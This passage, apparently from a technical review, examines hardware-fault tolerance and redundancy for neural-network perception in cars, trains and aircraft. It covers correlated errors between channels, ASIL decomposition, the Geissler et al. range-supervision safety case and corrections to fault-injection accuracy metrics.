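| Two channels, compared | System stops | 2 × 10^−5 | 2 × 10^−5 |
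| Two channels, compared | Both give the same wrong answer | under 10^−10 | up to 10^−7 |
| Two out of three | Two or more fail | 3 × 10^−10 | 10^−7 |
| Two out of four | Three or more fail | 4 × 10^−15 | 10^−7 |

Comparing two channels makes undetected errors much rarer, but the system stops twice as often as a single channel fails. Julitz and colleagues conclude that four-channel designs are considerably more reliable than three-channel ones. In this example, that advantage disappears once 1% of failures are shared between channels.

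To meet 10^−9 per hour with these three channels, at most about 0.007% of failures, or one in 14,000, could be shared. Measuring such a small share directly is impractical, because a channel that fails once per 100,000 hours takes 1.4 billion hours to accumulate 14,000 failures. If the share stays at 1%, each channel has to be 100 times more reliable, with a failure probability of 10^−7 per hour. Either way, the safety argument depends on finding and removing shared causes of failure, even if more channels are added.

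The figure of 3 × 10^−10 also assumes that all three channels are working at the start of every hour. If a failed channel stays down for the rest of a ten-hour flight, the chance of losing two channels is 3 × 10^−8 per flight, or 3 × 10^−9 per hour, which is over the limit. It is therefore very important to restart a channel after a soft error. If a car stops within a minute of the first failure, the chance of losing two channels to independent failures is only about 10^−11 per hour.

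Some causes of failure are easier to confine to one copy than others. A neutron that hits one chip does not affect a chip elsewhere on the board, but overheating can disable every channel in the same enclosure. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Channels can also receive the same bad input. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that combining cameras, radar and laser scanners may not help if software delays or freezes the data before it reaches the fusion stage. If three computers load their weights from one corrupted file, all three will run the same damaged network and their outputs will match.

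### Identical copies and different networks

Identical networks on separate chips protect against hardware faults but not against the network's own mistakes. If a detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand on fault-free hardware, three copies given the same images will miss the same pedestrians, and the voter will detect no disagreement. *SafeDSE* (2026), which presents a method for choosing safety architectures, likewise lists replication as the protection against random hardware faults in two-channel designs, and diversity as the protection against systematic faults.

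Diversity means building the channels differently, for example with different training data, network types or sensors. But different networks disagree even when nothing is broken. One may place a car at 40 metres and the other at 41.2, or one may detect a distant cyclist several frames earlier. *The Safety Shell* (2023) discusses a design in which a separate safety perception system checks the main one. Many insignificant differences between the two can trigger the fallback and stop the vehicle.

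The comparison therefore needs a tolerance. If it accepts differences of up to 2 metres, the car at 41.2 metres triggers no alarm, but neither does a hardware fault that shifts a distance by 1.5 metres. The system can also ignore brief disagreements. At 40 frames a second, waiting for ten consecutive mismatches takes a quarter of a second, which is half the reaction time that Qutub and colleagues allowed for a false target.

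The voting rule also determines which errors remain. If a car brakes whenever either of two detectors reports a pedestrian, it misses fewer people but brakes for the false detections of both. If both must agree, it brakes for fewer false detections but misses every pedestrian that either detector misses. A two-out-of-three vote can discard a correct detection that only one network made.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) concluded that a single learned channel on a driverless freight train could not achieve the hazard rate required for SIL 3, the second-strictest integrity level in railway safety. Their design uses two channels and a voter, which takes the shorter distance when both channels detect an obstacle and reports an error if the channels disagree for long. They recommend conventional image processing without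 AI for one channel. Their second option is to use two differently trained networks. In either case, they require a statistical test of the channels' independence.

### How independent are separately built channels?

Software engineers studied this question long before neural networks were common. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification and a voter compares the results. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes.

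Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs that students at two universities had written for a simplified missile-defence task. They ran each program on a million random inputs, and 23 of the programs were correct on more than 99.9% of them. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 that independence would predict. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some programmers had made the same subtle error in geometry, such as overlooking one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, so keeping the programmers apart did not prevent them.

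*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems writing the programs. Models from several developers wrote the 48 accepted programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs had calculated the wrong kind of circle around three points.

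Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Groups of three independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have averaged fewer than one. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which accounted for over half of individual failures. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) also reports that, across experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others, diversity can bring significant gains, but usually much smaller ones than independence would give.

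Neural networks show a similar problem. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small image classifiers and measured the correlation *ρ* between their errors. A correlation of 0 means that an error by one network says nothing about the other, and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same images. For two networks with the same small error rate *p*, the probability that both are wrong is approximately

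*ρp* + *p*².

If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in a thousand and their misses are independent, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. With a correlation of 0.58, the lowest in the study for fully different pairs, both would miss the same pedestrian about once in 1,700.

The table compares pairs that had the same training data, architecture and method of setting the initial weights against pairs that differed in all three. The last two columns are calculated from the reported correlations and average accuracies using the exact version of the formula, *ρp*(1 − *p*) + *p*².

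| Images | Pair | Error correlation | Average error rate | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten letters | Same | 0.71 | 8.8% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Handwritten letters | Different | 0.58 | 10.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Small photographs | Same | 0.73 | 27.7% | 22% | 8% |
| Small photographs | Different | 0.65 | 33.7% | 26% | 11% |

Training the networks on separate data reduced the correlation between their errors, while changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. But the more diverse pairs were also less accurate, so both networks were wrong together just as often on letters and more often on photographs. A lower correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a pair is safer.

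Even the fully different pairs of networks had error correlations close to 1 on the images with the least combined uncertainty, though the correlations fell to about 0.25 on the most uncertain images. The networks' confidence scores would therefore do little to help a voter spot shared errors.

Gottschalk and colleagues also trained networks to make different errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. In another test, they imitated separate sensors by showing each network a different view of three-dimensional digits. That lowered the correlation more efficiently, but not enough for the networks to count as independent. The team calls the results preliminary. They come from small networks with high error rates, and cameras and radar differ far more than two views of a digit.

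Proving independence is also difficult. Suppose two detectors each fail on one image in 10,000. To show that both fail on only one in 100 million, engineers must show that the correlation between the failures is no more than about 0.0001. By the team's calculation, this takes roughly 300 million test images or more, about as many as testing the pair directly. The statistical test that Gleirscher and colleagues require can therefore reveal strong dependence, but it can't realistically confirm the near-perfect independence that the strictest targets need. Butler and Finelli of NASA reached the same conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*.

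### Splitting an ASIL between channels

ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a strict requirement between redundant channels, a method called ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two requirements at B, one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. Each channel must be able to meet the safety requirement alone, and the channels must be sufficiently independent. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) also links the lower ASILs to redundancy and diversity.

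The split reduces the rigour required in developing each channel, but the hardware metrics still apply to the whole safety goal at its original ASIL. Two ASIL B channels that serve an ASIL D goal must therefore meet the 10 FIT limit together.

The method is attractive for perception because no single network is likely to meet the strictest requirements. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), one engineer described using several algorithms and sensors in parallel so that they would be very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. Each component then had a requirement it could reasonably meet.

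Two copies of one network don't justify splitting a safety requirement between them, because they share every systematic error. The case is stronger for two different networks, but they may still share sources of error that their designers haven't noticed. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) examined a project with two networks and two sets of road-lane annotations. The second set turned out to be the first with a constant offset, so any labelling mistake probably appeared in both. The networks also used the same camera, so a fault in it could make both fail.

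Redundancy may also fail to justify a lower ASIL for each trained network. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes three or more redundant components with different models, training data and development teams, but cautions that each one may still need protection against systematic failures at the original ASIL. In that case, splitting the safety requirement among them would save little work.

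The case for splitting a safety requirement between two channels is stronger when a neural network is paired with a conventional channel that uses a different sensor, such as a radar-based safety cage. Heavy rain could still impair both. According to Fraunhofer's summary of its work, an industry working group on automated-driving architectures still describes making channels sufficiently independent as a key challenge, and is studying how to argue that they are.

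### Redundant computers in aircraft and cars

The Boeing 777's flight-control system is a standard example of triple redundancy with a reliable voter. Each of its three main computers contains three different types of processor, so a flaw in one type should not disable the whole system. These computers run conventional control software, not camera perception. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) describes triple redundancy as too expensive for automated cars and instead proposes a backup channel with simpler algorithms and fewer sensors, plus an emergency channel that just stops the car without using sensors.

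Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén, in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, analyzed a fictional system that helps pilots find the runway in fog. Showing the pilot a wrong reference point would be catastrophic, so the strictest aviation limits apply. One network looks for runway surfaces and markings, mainly in infrared images, and another looks for lights with a low-light sensor. The system then checks their results against a database of known runway positions, which is a more convincing independent check than another network because a database cannot repeat a network's visual mistake. The team acknowledges that the benefit of two differently trained networks would be hard to measure except through validation tests.

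Tesla's 2019 driving computer has two identical chips with separate power supplies and memory. According to WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, both chips receive data from all the cameras and each produces its own driving plan. A lockstep processor checks that the plans match before the car acts on them. VentureBeat's *Tesla claims its latest self driving chip is six times more powerful* quotes Elon Musk saying at the launch that any part could fail and the car would keep driving. That is plausible if one chip stops working, because the other still receives all the images. If the chips produce different but reasonable-looking plans, the comparison alone doesn't show which to follow.

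In this arrangement, both chips have to run enough of the perception software to form a complete plan. But Cadence reported that Tesla's engineers said at a 2019 conference that the chips could run either redundantly or separately. Running them separately frees computing power for larger networks, but the chips' plans are then no longer compared. The hardware design is therefore not enough to determine how much redundancy a Tesla on the road has today.

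Waymo describes a secondary computer that always runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects a failure of the main one. This is a fail-degraded design, and the description does not say that the second computer runs the full perception network. Fox News reported in August 2026 that the two computing systems in Waymo's newest design can both run full workloads in parallel during normal driving, and that either can take over from the other. Both accounts explain how the car handles the loss of a computer, but neither mentions comparing the computers' outputs or explains how the car would detect silent data corruption in one that still appears to work.

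Zoox (2026) describes a different kind of second channel in its safety case, a collision checker that uses its own perception and algorithms to assess the main system's planned path and can intervene if the path is unsafe. According to the company's job advertisement *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, the checker combines geometric methods with deep learning and has tight limits on computing power, so it is not a copy of the full network. It could catch an imminent collision whether a bit flip or an ordinary network error caused it. However, it still depends on the vehicle's sensors, and it may not prevent the car from braking for an object that isn't there.

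## What does a complete fault-tolerance argument for a classifier look like?

A complete fault-tolerance argument gives the rate of hardware faults and shows that the system detects and corrects the dangerous ones, and that the remaining errors are rare and mild enough for the intended use. In 2021, Geissler and colleagues published an example, which they call a prototypical safety case, for image classifiers with range supervision. This method compares activations with bounds from fault-free runs. Their measurements strongly support the claims about detection and correction, at least for single bit flips in floating-point networks. A manufacturer would have to supply the fault rate, the safety target and the fallback system.

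### Goals, context and evidence

Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly introduced at the University of York. The top goal is a claim about the system. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains that strategies break this goal into smaller and smaller ones until evidence supports each directly. Engineers attach context and assumptions to the goals that depend on them.

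Suppose the top goal is that flipped bits in stored weights will not make a car miss pedestrians. The strategy could be to treat single and double flips separately. The evidence might be a test report showing that the memory's error-correcting code repairs single flips, and a test showing that the car switches to a backup in time after a double flip. A stated assumption would be that three or more flips in one word are too rare to matter. An assessor who doubts that assumption can see which claim depends on it.

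*A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) points out that a GSN diagram does not show whether the evidence is sufficient. A neat diagram can therefore contain a poor argument. One remedy the paper describes is a separate "confidence argument", which gives the reasons for trusting the main one.

The top goal in Geissler and colleagues' diagram is that the system is sufficiently safe in the presence of soft errors. Three subgoals support it.

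| Goal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The system detects critical soft errors | Harmful faults almost always push an activation out of bounds, where range checks find it. A separate check finds infinities and NaNs. |
| The system mitigates soft errors | Correcting out-of-range values makes wrong answers much rarer. A rerun or a fallback system deals with infinities and NaNs. |
| The system does not make errors more severe | In a traffic-camera test, the remaining errors were no more severe on average than those without protection. |

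### Detecting harmful bit flips

The detection test used three image classifiers (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet) and 1,000 photographs from 20 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The researchers had recorded the bounds on 143,000 training images. For each test image, they flipped one random bit of a 32-bit weight or activation. They made 10,000 such injections and repeated the experiment ten times. The software checked for out-of-range values but did not correct them, so the results show the faults' effects without protection.

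| Network | Location of fault | Silent corruption | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Weight | 1.8% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| ResNet-50 | Activation | 1.3% | 1.0 | 0.980 |
| VGG-16 | Weight | 2.4% | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| VGG-16 | Activation | 1.6% | 1.0 | 0.820 |
| AlexNet | Weight | 2.2% | 0.989 | 1.0 |
| AlexNet | Activation | 1.3% | 0.994 | 0.913 |

Recall is the share of silent corruptions that triggered at least one range check. Precision is the share of alarms, excluding those in runs with infinities or NaNs, that came with a silent corruption. For activation faults in VGG-16, about 78 of every 100 alarms came with a silent corruption, 5 with an infinity or NaN, and 17 with a correct answer, so precision is 78/(78 + 17), or 0.82.

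Precision is lower for VGG-16 because its activations are larger. Its layers' upper bounds reach 360, compared with 45 in ResNet-50. If an activation of 100 has a bound of 360, flipping one of the lower exponent bits can turn it into 400. That triggers an alarm, but the change is often too small to affect the label. Flipping the top exponent bit caused 96% of silent corruptions from activation faults in ResNet-50, but only 40% in VGG-16 and 25% in AlexNet.

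Every alarm in this experiment followed a real fault, so a precision of 0.82 is not a serious weakness. False alarms on healthy hardware matter more. If one weight is corrupted every million hours, a camera network running at 40 frames a second processes 144 billion images between faults. Even one false alarm per billion images would produce 144 false alarms for every real fault. The study had far too few fault-free runs to rule out such a low rate.

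The paper also uses the wrong figure for the probability of detection. It uses the proportion of alarms that coincide with a silent corruption, infinity or NaN, which is above 0.99 for weight faults. A safety argument needs the proportion of harmful faults that trigger an alarm, which recall measures for silent corruptions. The error makes little difference for weight faults because both figures are close to 1, but for activation faults in VGG-16 the paper's method would give 0.83 when recall is 1.0.

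### Correcting out-of-range values

Geissler and colleagues compared five ways of replacing an out-of-range value. Two came from earlier work: clamping it to the nearest bound and setting it to zero. The other three were new:

- Rescaling maps large values back into the normal range in proportion to their size, which preserves some of the differences between them.
- Backflip uses the size of the value to guess which bit flipped. A value more than 2^64 times the upper bound must come from the top exponent bit, so the original was below 2 and the software substitutes zero. It replaces values between twice the bound and that limit with 2, and smaller excesses with the bound itself.
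- Feature-map averaging uses the other grids of activations in the same layer. It replaces the corrupted value with the average value at the same position in the grids that have no out-of-range values.

The researchers tested 500 sets of weight faults on 1,000 images each, and 100,000 sets of activation faults on one image each. They flipped only sign and exponent bits, so the corruption rates are several times higher than in the detection test. The table shows silent corruption rates for AlexNet, the network that still had the highest rates with the best methods.

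| Correction | 1 weight fault | 10 weight faults | 1 activation fault | 10 activation faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 62.4% | 3.8% | 31.9% |
| Clamping | 5.0% | 54.9% | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Rescaling | 1.6% | 21.1% | 1.0% | 24.2% |
| Feature-map averaging | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 16.4% |
| Setting to zero | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Backflip | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Backflip and setting values to zero were the best methods overall. Across all three networks, they reduced silent corruption to about 1% or less, cutting it at least 50-fold for weight faults and 38-fold for activation faults. The two methods do the same thing after most flips of the top exponent bit, because backflip also replaces the resulting huge values with zero. Zeroing is simpler and needs fewer operations, so these results give little reason to prefer backflip.

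These rates exclude runs that produced an infinity or NaN, which correction did not reliably prevent. With ten weight faults, such runs still made up 22% of the total in VGG-16 and 26% in AlexNet after correction, although in ResNet-50 they fell from 15% to 0.2%. Ten simultaneous faults are unlikely if upsets are isolated, but even a single fault in AlexNet caused an infinity or NaN in about 3% of runs, and correction reduced this only slightly. The fallback system would therefore have to handle roughly 30 times as many faults as remain silent. The design's safety depends heavily on that fallback, which the experiments did not include.

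### Which wrong answers are dangerous?

The third goal concerns the severity of errors, because correction could make them rarer but worse on average. For example, the classifier could miss a pedestrian whom it would only have mislabelled as a cyclist had the fault been left uncorrected.

To test it, Geissler and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on MIOVision, a set of traffic-camera images with 11 classes, and selected 1,100 images that the fault-free network classified correctly. They divided the classes into three groups: vulnerable road users (pedestrians and bicycles), other road users (such as cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles) and background. They counted an error as dangerous if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a car or a car for background. They assumed that errors within a group, or towards a more vulnerable one, would lead to similar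 or more cautious driving.

| Faults and correction | Silent corruption | Dangerous corruption | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 weight fault, none | 6.8% | 2.8% | 41% |
| 1 weight fault, clamping | 1.0% | 0.3% | 30% |
| 10 weight faults, none | 33.1% | 12.0% | 36% |
| 10 weight faults, clamping | 4.1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 1 activation fault, none | 2.8% | 2.2% | 79% |
| 10 activation faults, none | 20.1% | 15.5% | 77% |
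| 10 activation faults, rescaling | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70% |

Activation faults caused fewer errors than weight faults, but a much larger share of those errors were dangerous. Activation faults most often changed an object's label to background, which is always dangerous under these rules. Weight faults most often changed other labels to "car", the class with the most training images, and most of those errors counted as harmless.

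Correction reduced dangerous and harmless errors by similar proportions. With zeroing or backflip, dangerous errors fell to 0.0% after rounding, so too few remained to measure the share of errors that were dangerous. These results support the third goal for this set of images.

However, the grouping is crude. Motorcycles are in the same group as trucks, so mistaking a motorcyclist for a truck counts as harmless. Seeing a pedestrian where there is only background also counts as harmless, although it might make a car brake hard for no reason.

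### Testing the risk formula

Geissler and colleagues combine the three goals in a formula. For each type of fault, the probability of loss is

P_loss = P_failure × [(1 − P_detection) + (1 − P_mitigation)].

The total risk is the sum of P_loss × severity over all fault types. In the traffic-camera test, severity is 1 for a dangerous error and 0 for a harmless one.

The formula cannot be exact. Without protection, P_detection and P_mitigation are both 0, so the bracket equals 2 and the probability of loss is twice the probability of failure. If a harmful fault occurs once in a million hours, the formula gives two losses in that time.

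To find the exact form, let *D* be the probability of detecting a harmful fault and *M* the probability of correcting it once detected. A loss can happen in two ways. Either the system misses the fault, with probability 1 − *D*, or it detects the fault but fails to correct it, with probability *D*(1 − *M*). Adding these gives

(1 − *D*) + *D*(1 − *M*) = 1 − *DM*.

The published sum exceeds this by (1 − *D*)(1 − *M*), because it counts faults that would escape both steps twice.

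| *D* | *M* | Published sum | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.023 | 0.02294 |

The sum is a good approximation when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 1. It never understates the risk, but it exaggerates the benefit of adding protection because it gives the unprotected system a risk of 2 instead of 1.

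P_failure must be the rate of faults that would change the classifier's answer, not the rate of all bit flips. About 98% of flips do no harm and rarely trigger an alarm, so counting them as missed faults would make the protection look almost useless.

The paper also uses the silent corruption rate that remains after correction as the chance that mitigation fails. That rate already includes harmful faults that stayed within bounds, so adding 1 − P_detection counts them twice. A simpler calculation multiplies the upset rate by the share of flips that still change the answer after correction.

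### From bit flips to failures per hour

The experiments do not include a failure rate per hour, so converting the results requires an assumption. Suppose bit flips corrupt a car's stored weights at a rate of 1,000 FIT, or once per million hours. This number is an illustration and not a measurement. For ResNet-50, 1.8% of these flips silently change the answer for a given image, which gives

1,000 FIT × 0.018 = 18 FIT.

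That rate is above the 10 FIT that ISO 26262 allows for an entire ASIL D safety goal. A fifty-fold reduction lowers it to 0.36 FIT, which could fit within the perception chip's share of those 10 FIT.

The two factors come from different experiments. The 1.8% applies to flips in any of the 32 bits, while the fifty-fold reduction applies to flips in the sign and exponent. Combining them is reasonable if flips in the fraction never matter, and Geissler and colleagues found no corruption from those bits. The fifty-fold reduction was also the smallest across three networks, and ResNet-50 had a larger one.

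A larger problem is that a weight fault persists until the weights are reloaded, and a car would process thousands of images before then. The 1.8% is only the chance that a flip spoils one particular image. Almost all the harmful flips hit the top exponent bit. One flip in 32 hits that bit, and about 58% of the flips there changed the answer for a given image. If every flip of that bit eventually spoiled at least one image, the unprotected rate would be about 31 FIT instead of 18. The rate after protection could rise for the same reason.

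The assumed upset rate matters even more. At the 20.49 FIT per megabit that Li and colleagues used for on-chip memory, the 800 megabits of ResNet-50's weights would have a total upset rate of about 16,400 FIT. The same calculation gives 295 FIT without protection and 5.9 FIT with it, which is more than half of the ASIL D limit. Main memory can have a very different rate, and error-correcting codes would reduce how many flips reach the network. The same fault-injection results could therefore lead to a pass or a failure, depending on the memory.

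### Conditions of the argument

Geissler and colleagues list seven conditions as context for their goals. Each one leaves something for a manufacturer to establish.

| Condition | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|
| The network is a trained classifier with range checks, and the test images represent its inputs | That the results hold for the actual network and road scenes |
| A suitable, separate set of images exists for recording the bounds | That it includes rare but genuine high activations |
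| The end user defines "sufficiently safe" | The required limit on risk |
| The chance of a soft error is known | The upset rate of the actual memory, after any error correction |
| The injected faults represent real soft errors | That flips in control circuits or several bits at once do not change the result |
| The number format has eight exponent bits | A new argument for 8-bit integers, or for 16-bit formats with fewer exponent bits |
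| A rerun or fallback system can handle uncorrectable errors | That it responds in time and does not share the fault |

The argument covers only soft errors, so permanent faults need their own goals and evidence. It also lacks a goal for the range checks. The fault-injection experiments covered the network's weights and layer outputs, but not the stored bounds. If a flipped bit makes an upper bound very large, the check on that layer stops working without any visible effect, which ISO 26262 would treat as a latent fault. If a flipped bit makes the bound very small, zeroing could erase most of the layer's output. The bounds take up very little memory, so engineers could store several copies or verify them with a checksum with little overhead.

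### Hardware faults in other safety cases

Safety cases for learned perception usually have a different focus. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a general method for building them. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a GSN pattern that developers fill in with their own evidence. The method is still in use. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) builds on similar patterns for an object detector and calculates a confidence value for the safety case.

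AMLAS defines a machine-learning component as a trained model together with the hardware and software that run it. But its deployment stage mainly considers whether the hardware is suitable, for example whether the computer is powerful enough for the network. That stage also requires the system to monitor the model's outputs and internal states for errors. Range supervision would meet part of this requirement, although the guidance focuses mainly on the model's own uncertainty. Hawkins and colleagues limit AMLAS to the learned component and warn against using it without other safety standards.

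The safety case for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a simulator, is a detailed public application of AMLAS. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) released the software together with all 34 items of evidence that AMLAS calls for. When radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects objects that look unlike the training data. In 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, the system braked every time and avoided 23 collisions.

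Publishing the evidence makes mistakes easier to find. One SMIRK requirement is that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian in at most one frame. This means at most 1% of sequences may contain two or more misses, but the limit in the results table is 3%. The independent test measured 2.3% with the anomaly detector on, which meets the limit in the table but not the one in the written requirement.

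The SMIRK safety case makes no claim about hardware faults. It assumes that earlier work on functional safety and SOTIF correctly defined the requirements for the learned component. This division is reasonable, since hardware faults belong under ISO 26262. But if the hardware team treats the network as ordinary software and the machine-learning team assumes that the chip always works, neither team would test how a flipped bit in a weight affects pedestrian detection.

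One design choice in SMIRK shows why that test matters. Once the anomaly detector rejects an object, the system ignores that object in all later frames. On healthy hardware, this helps prevent braking for traffic cones. But if a soft error made the detector reject a real pedestrian in one frame, the system would not brake for that person at all, even though such a fault normally lasts only 100 milliseconds at SMIRK's 10 frames a second.

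SMIRK's hazard analysis also conflicts with the severity test in the traffic-camera study. Borg and colleagues rate braking for a pedestrian who isn't there as potentially fatal because the driver can't counteract it, while Geissler and colleagues count the same kind of mistake as harmless. An argument about hardware faults in an emergency braking system would have to use that system's own severity ratings, which could increase the share of errors counted as dangerous.

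The battery study by Skoglund and colleagues comes closer to covering hardware faults in a safety assessment. They held single bits at 0 or 1 in the charge estimator's voltage, current and temperature readings. Holding bits at 0 changed the temperature data the most but affected the charge estimate the least, so the size of the change to an input was a poor guide to the error in the estimate. They corrupted only the inputs, so the tests do not show what happens when a fault corrupts a weight or activation.

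Engineers could add Geissler and colleagues' argument to the deployment stage of an AMLAS safety case, which already includes claims that the system monitors erroneous behaviour and responds acceptably. The detection results would support the claim about monitoring, and the correction results and fallback would support the claim about the response. For SMIRK, the engineers would first have to repeat the fault injections on its object detector. They would also need new lower bounds, because those in the 2021 study were all zero and SMIRK's detector uses an activation function that lets small negative values through. With a lower bound of zero, the check would flag these normal activations as faults.

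## Why is a small measured loss of accuracy not enough for a safety case?

An accuracy figure from a fault-injection test measures how well a network works once a fault has occurred, but not how often faults occur, and it counts all wrong answers equally. If engineers flip one random bit per test and a classifier's accuracy falls by one percentage point, every flip may have caused errors on one image in a hundred, or one flip in a hundred may have caused errors on every image. In the second case, a car's vision could fail completely until the car reloads the weights. Average precision, the usual score for object detectors, can leave out even more of this detail.

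To get from such a figure to an acceptable risk, a manufacturer has to answer several further questions.

| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| How many faults occur per hour? | Radiation-beam tests or field records, and the amount of hardware |
| How exposed is each stored or computed value? | The chip's design and the order in which it does the calculations |
| Do the injected faults resemble real ones? | Circuit-level injection and beam tests |
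| How many harmful faults escape the protection? | Enough injections to support a confidence limit |
| How long does the wrong output last? | Tests that keep the fault in place from frame to frame |
| Which wrong outputs are dangerous in this vehicle? | The hazard analysis and driving simulations |
| How much risk is acceptable? | Standards, regulators and the manufacturer's own criteria |

### From one fault to one hour

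*Thales* (Tyagi, Gan and colleagues, 2022) uses "resiliency accuracy" to mean a network's average accuracy given that one soft error has occurred. Safety rules instead limit failures per hour, and a network can look good by one measure and bad by the other.

Suppose a chip's flip-flops suffer upsets at a combined rate of 100 FIT, or one every 10 million hours on average. At 30 frames a second, the chip processes about 1.1 trillion images between upsets. If each upset affects at most one image and lowers the expected accuracy on it by ten percentage points, average accuracy over the life of the fleet falls by at most about one part in ten trillion, which is too little to measure. But if more than 1% of the upsets cause a dangerous failure, the chip's rate of dangerous failures still exceeds a limit of 1 FIT.

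Higher accuracy under faults does not guarantee fewer severe failures either. Tyagi and colleagues compared ten networks, counting a fault as a failure if it lowered accuracy by at least a set amount. Accuracy under faults correlated strongly with the failure rate when that amount was 20% (−0.90), but less strongly when it was 40% (−0.53).

### Correcting the usual formula

Common software tools estimate accuracy under faults by picking a weight or activation at random, flipping one of its bits and running the network. They repeat this many times and average the results:

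usual estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ *A*(*j*),

where *N* is the number of bits that could flip and *A*(*j*) is the accuracy when bit *j* flips. This gives every bit the same chance of a fault. In a real chip, a value is exposed only while a circuit holds it, and some values stay there far longer than others. On the accelerators that Tyagi and colleagues modelled, a weight in YOLOv3's first convolutional layer was about 60 times as likely to suffer a fault as one in the twelfth.

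The corrected formula weights each result by the probability *p*(*j*) that the fault hits that bit:

corrected estimate = Σ *p*(*j*) × *A*(*j*).

If all flip-flops are equally sensitive, the probability for a whole value, such as one weight, is the product of three factors:

- the share of the running time that the chip spends on the value's layer;
- the share of flip-flops that hold this type of value;
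- one divided by the number of values of this type in the layer.

Dividing the product by the number of bits in the value gives *p*(*j*) for one bit. In one of the modelled accelerators, 30.56% of the flip-flops hold weights. If a layer takes 10% of the running time and has 1,000 weights, each weight has a probability of 0.1 × 0.3056 / 1,000, or about 3 × 10^−5. In a layer with the same running time but a million weights, the probability is 3 × 10^−8. The usual formula would treat the two weights as equally exposed.

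The researchers checked these probabilities against circuit-level simulation. For one small layer, they injected a fault into every flip-flop in every clock cycle, for a total of 2.6 billion injections. For each of the other workloads, they sampled 332,000 fault sites. The calculated and simulated probabilities agreed almost perfectly. The accuracy estimate also had to allow for idle hardware, because ResNet-18 used the flip-flops only 37% of the time and a fault in an idle one does no harm. The simulated accuracy under faults was 88.4%, while the formula gave 87.0% with this allowance and 82.8% without it.

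On NVIDIA's open-source accelerator, AlexNet's measured loss of accuracy was 0.7% with the usual method and 11.4% with the corrected one. For YOLOv3, the correction raised the measured loss from 1.2 to 8.2 points of average precision.

Most of the increase comes from crashes, which the usual tools ignore. About 11% of the accelerator's flip-flops control the whole calculation, and a fault in one of them usually stops it, which the researchers counted as an accuracy of zero. When they left these faults out, the corrected loss was slightly smaller than the usual tools had estimated, because a corrupted weight reaches only some of the outputs before the chip replaces it.

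The 11.4% figure includes both crashes and wrong labels. The manufacturer needs a separate rate for each in its safety case, because a watchdog timer can detect a crash and trigger a fallback but can't detect a wrong label.

### What injected bit flips leave out

Most software studies share a few assumptions. Chen and colleagues assume that memory has its own protection, that control logic suffers no faults, and that each fault flips one bit. They cite earlier work in which multi-bit errors spread through a program much as single-bit errors do. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) goes further and presents software bit flips as an efficient model of hardware faults that can supply vulnerability figures for safety cases.

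Rech accepts this model for memory, where a particle strike does flip stored bits. The model works less well for logic, because a fault in a circuit that carries out an instruction can change the result in ways that a one-bit or two-bit flip does not reproduce. Software injection also can't reach a graphics processor's scheduler or thread controls, because programmers have no access to them. These gaps matter because, in the beam tests of YOLO described earlier, most of the errors that remained with memory protection on came from logic and changed the detections.

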